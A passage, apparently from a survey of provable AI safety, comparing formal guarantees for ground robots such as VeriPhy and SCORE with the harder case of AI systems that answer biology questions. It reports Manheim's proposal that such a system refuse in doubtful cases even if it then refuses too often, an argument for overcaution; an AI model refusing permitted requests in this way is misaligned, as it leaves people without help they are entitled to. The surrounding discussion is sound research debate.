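The robot cases are therefore evidence against the claim that the physical world is always too complicated to model, since a crude model can be enough if it errs on the side of caution. But these cases depend on features that many AI systems lack. A warehouse truck can nearly always stop safely, and a few measurable quantities, such as braking distance, describe the danger. An AI system that answers questions about biology has no comparable quantities, and the harm depends on what people later do with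 its answers. Manheim suggests specifying what such a system may lawfully help with and letting it refuse in doubtful cases, even if it then refuses too often. This avoids having to model the human body, but Manheim concedes that turning the law into a formal specification is difficult.

Dietterich suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring its progress by how far the assumptions shrink. By this measure, progress on ground robots has been uneven. VeriPhy replaced assumptions about rounding and the compiler with proofs, and Geng and colleagues replaced an assumed sensor error with measured limits. But *SCORE*, from 2026, still limits its guarantee to obstacles the robot has perceived.
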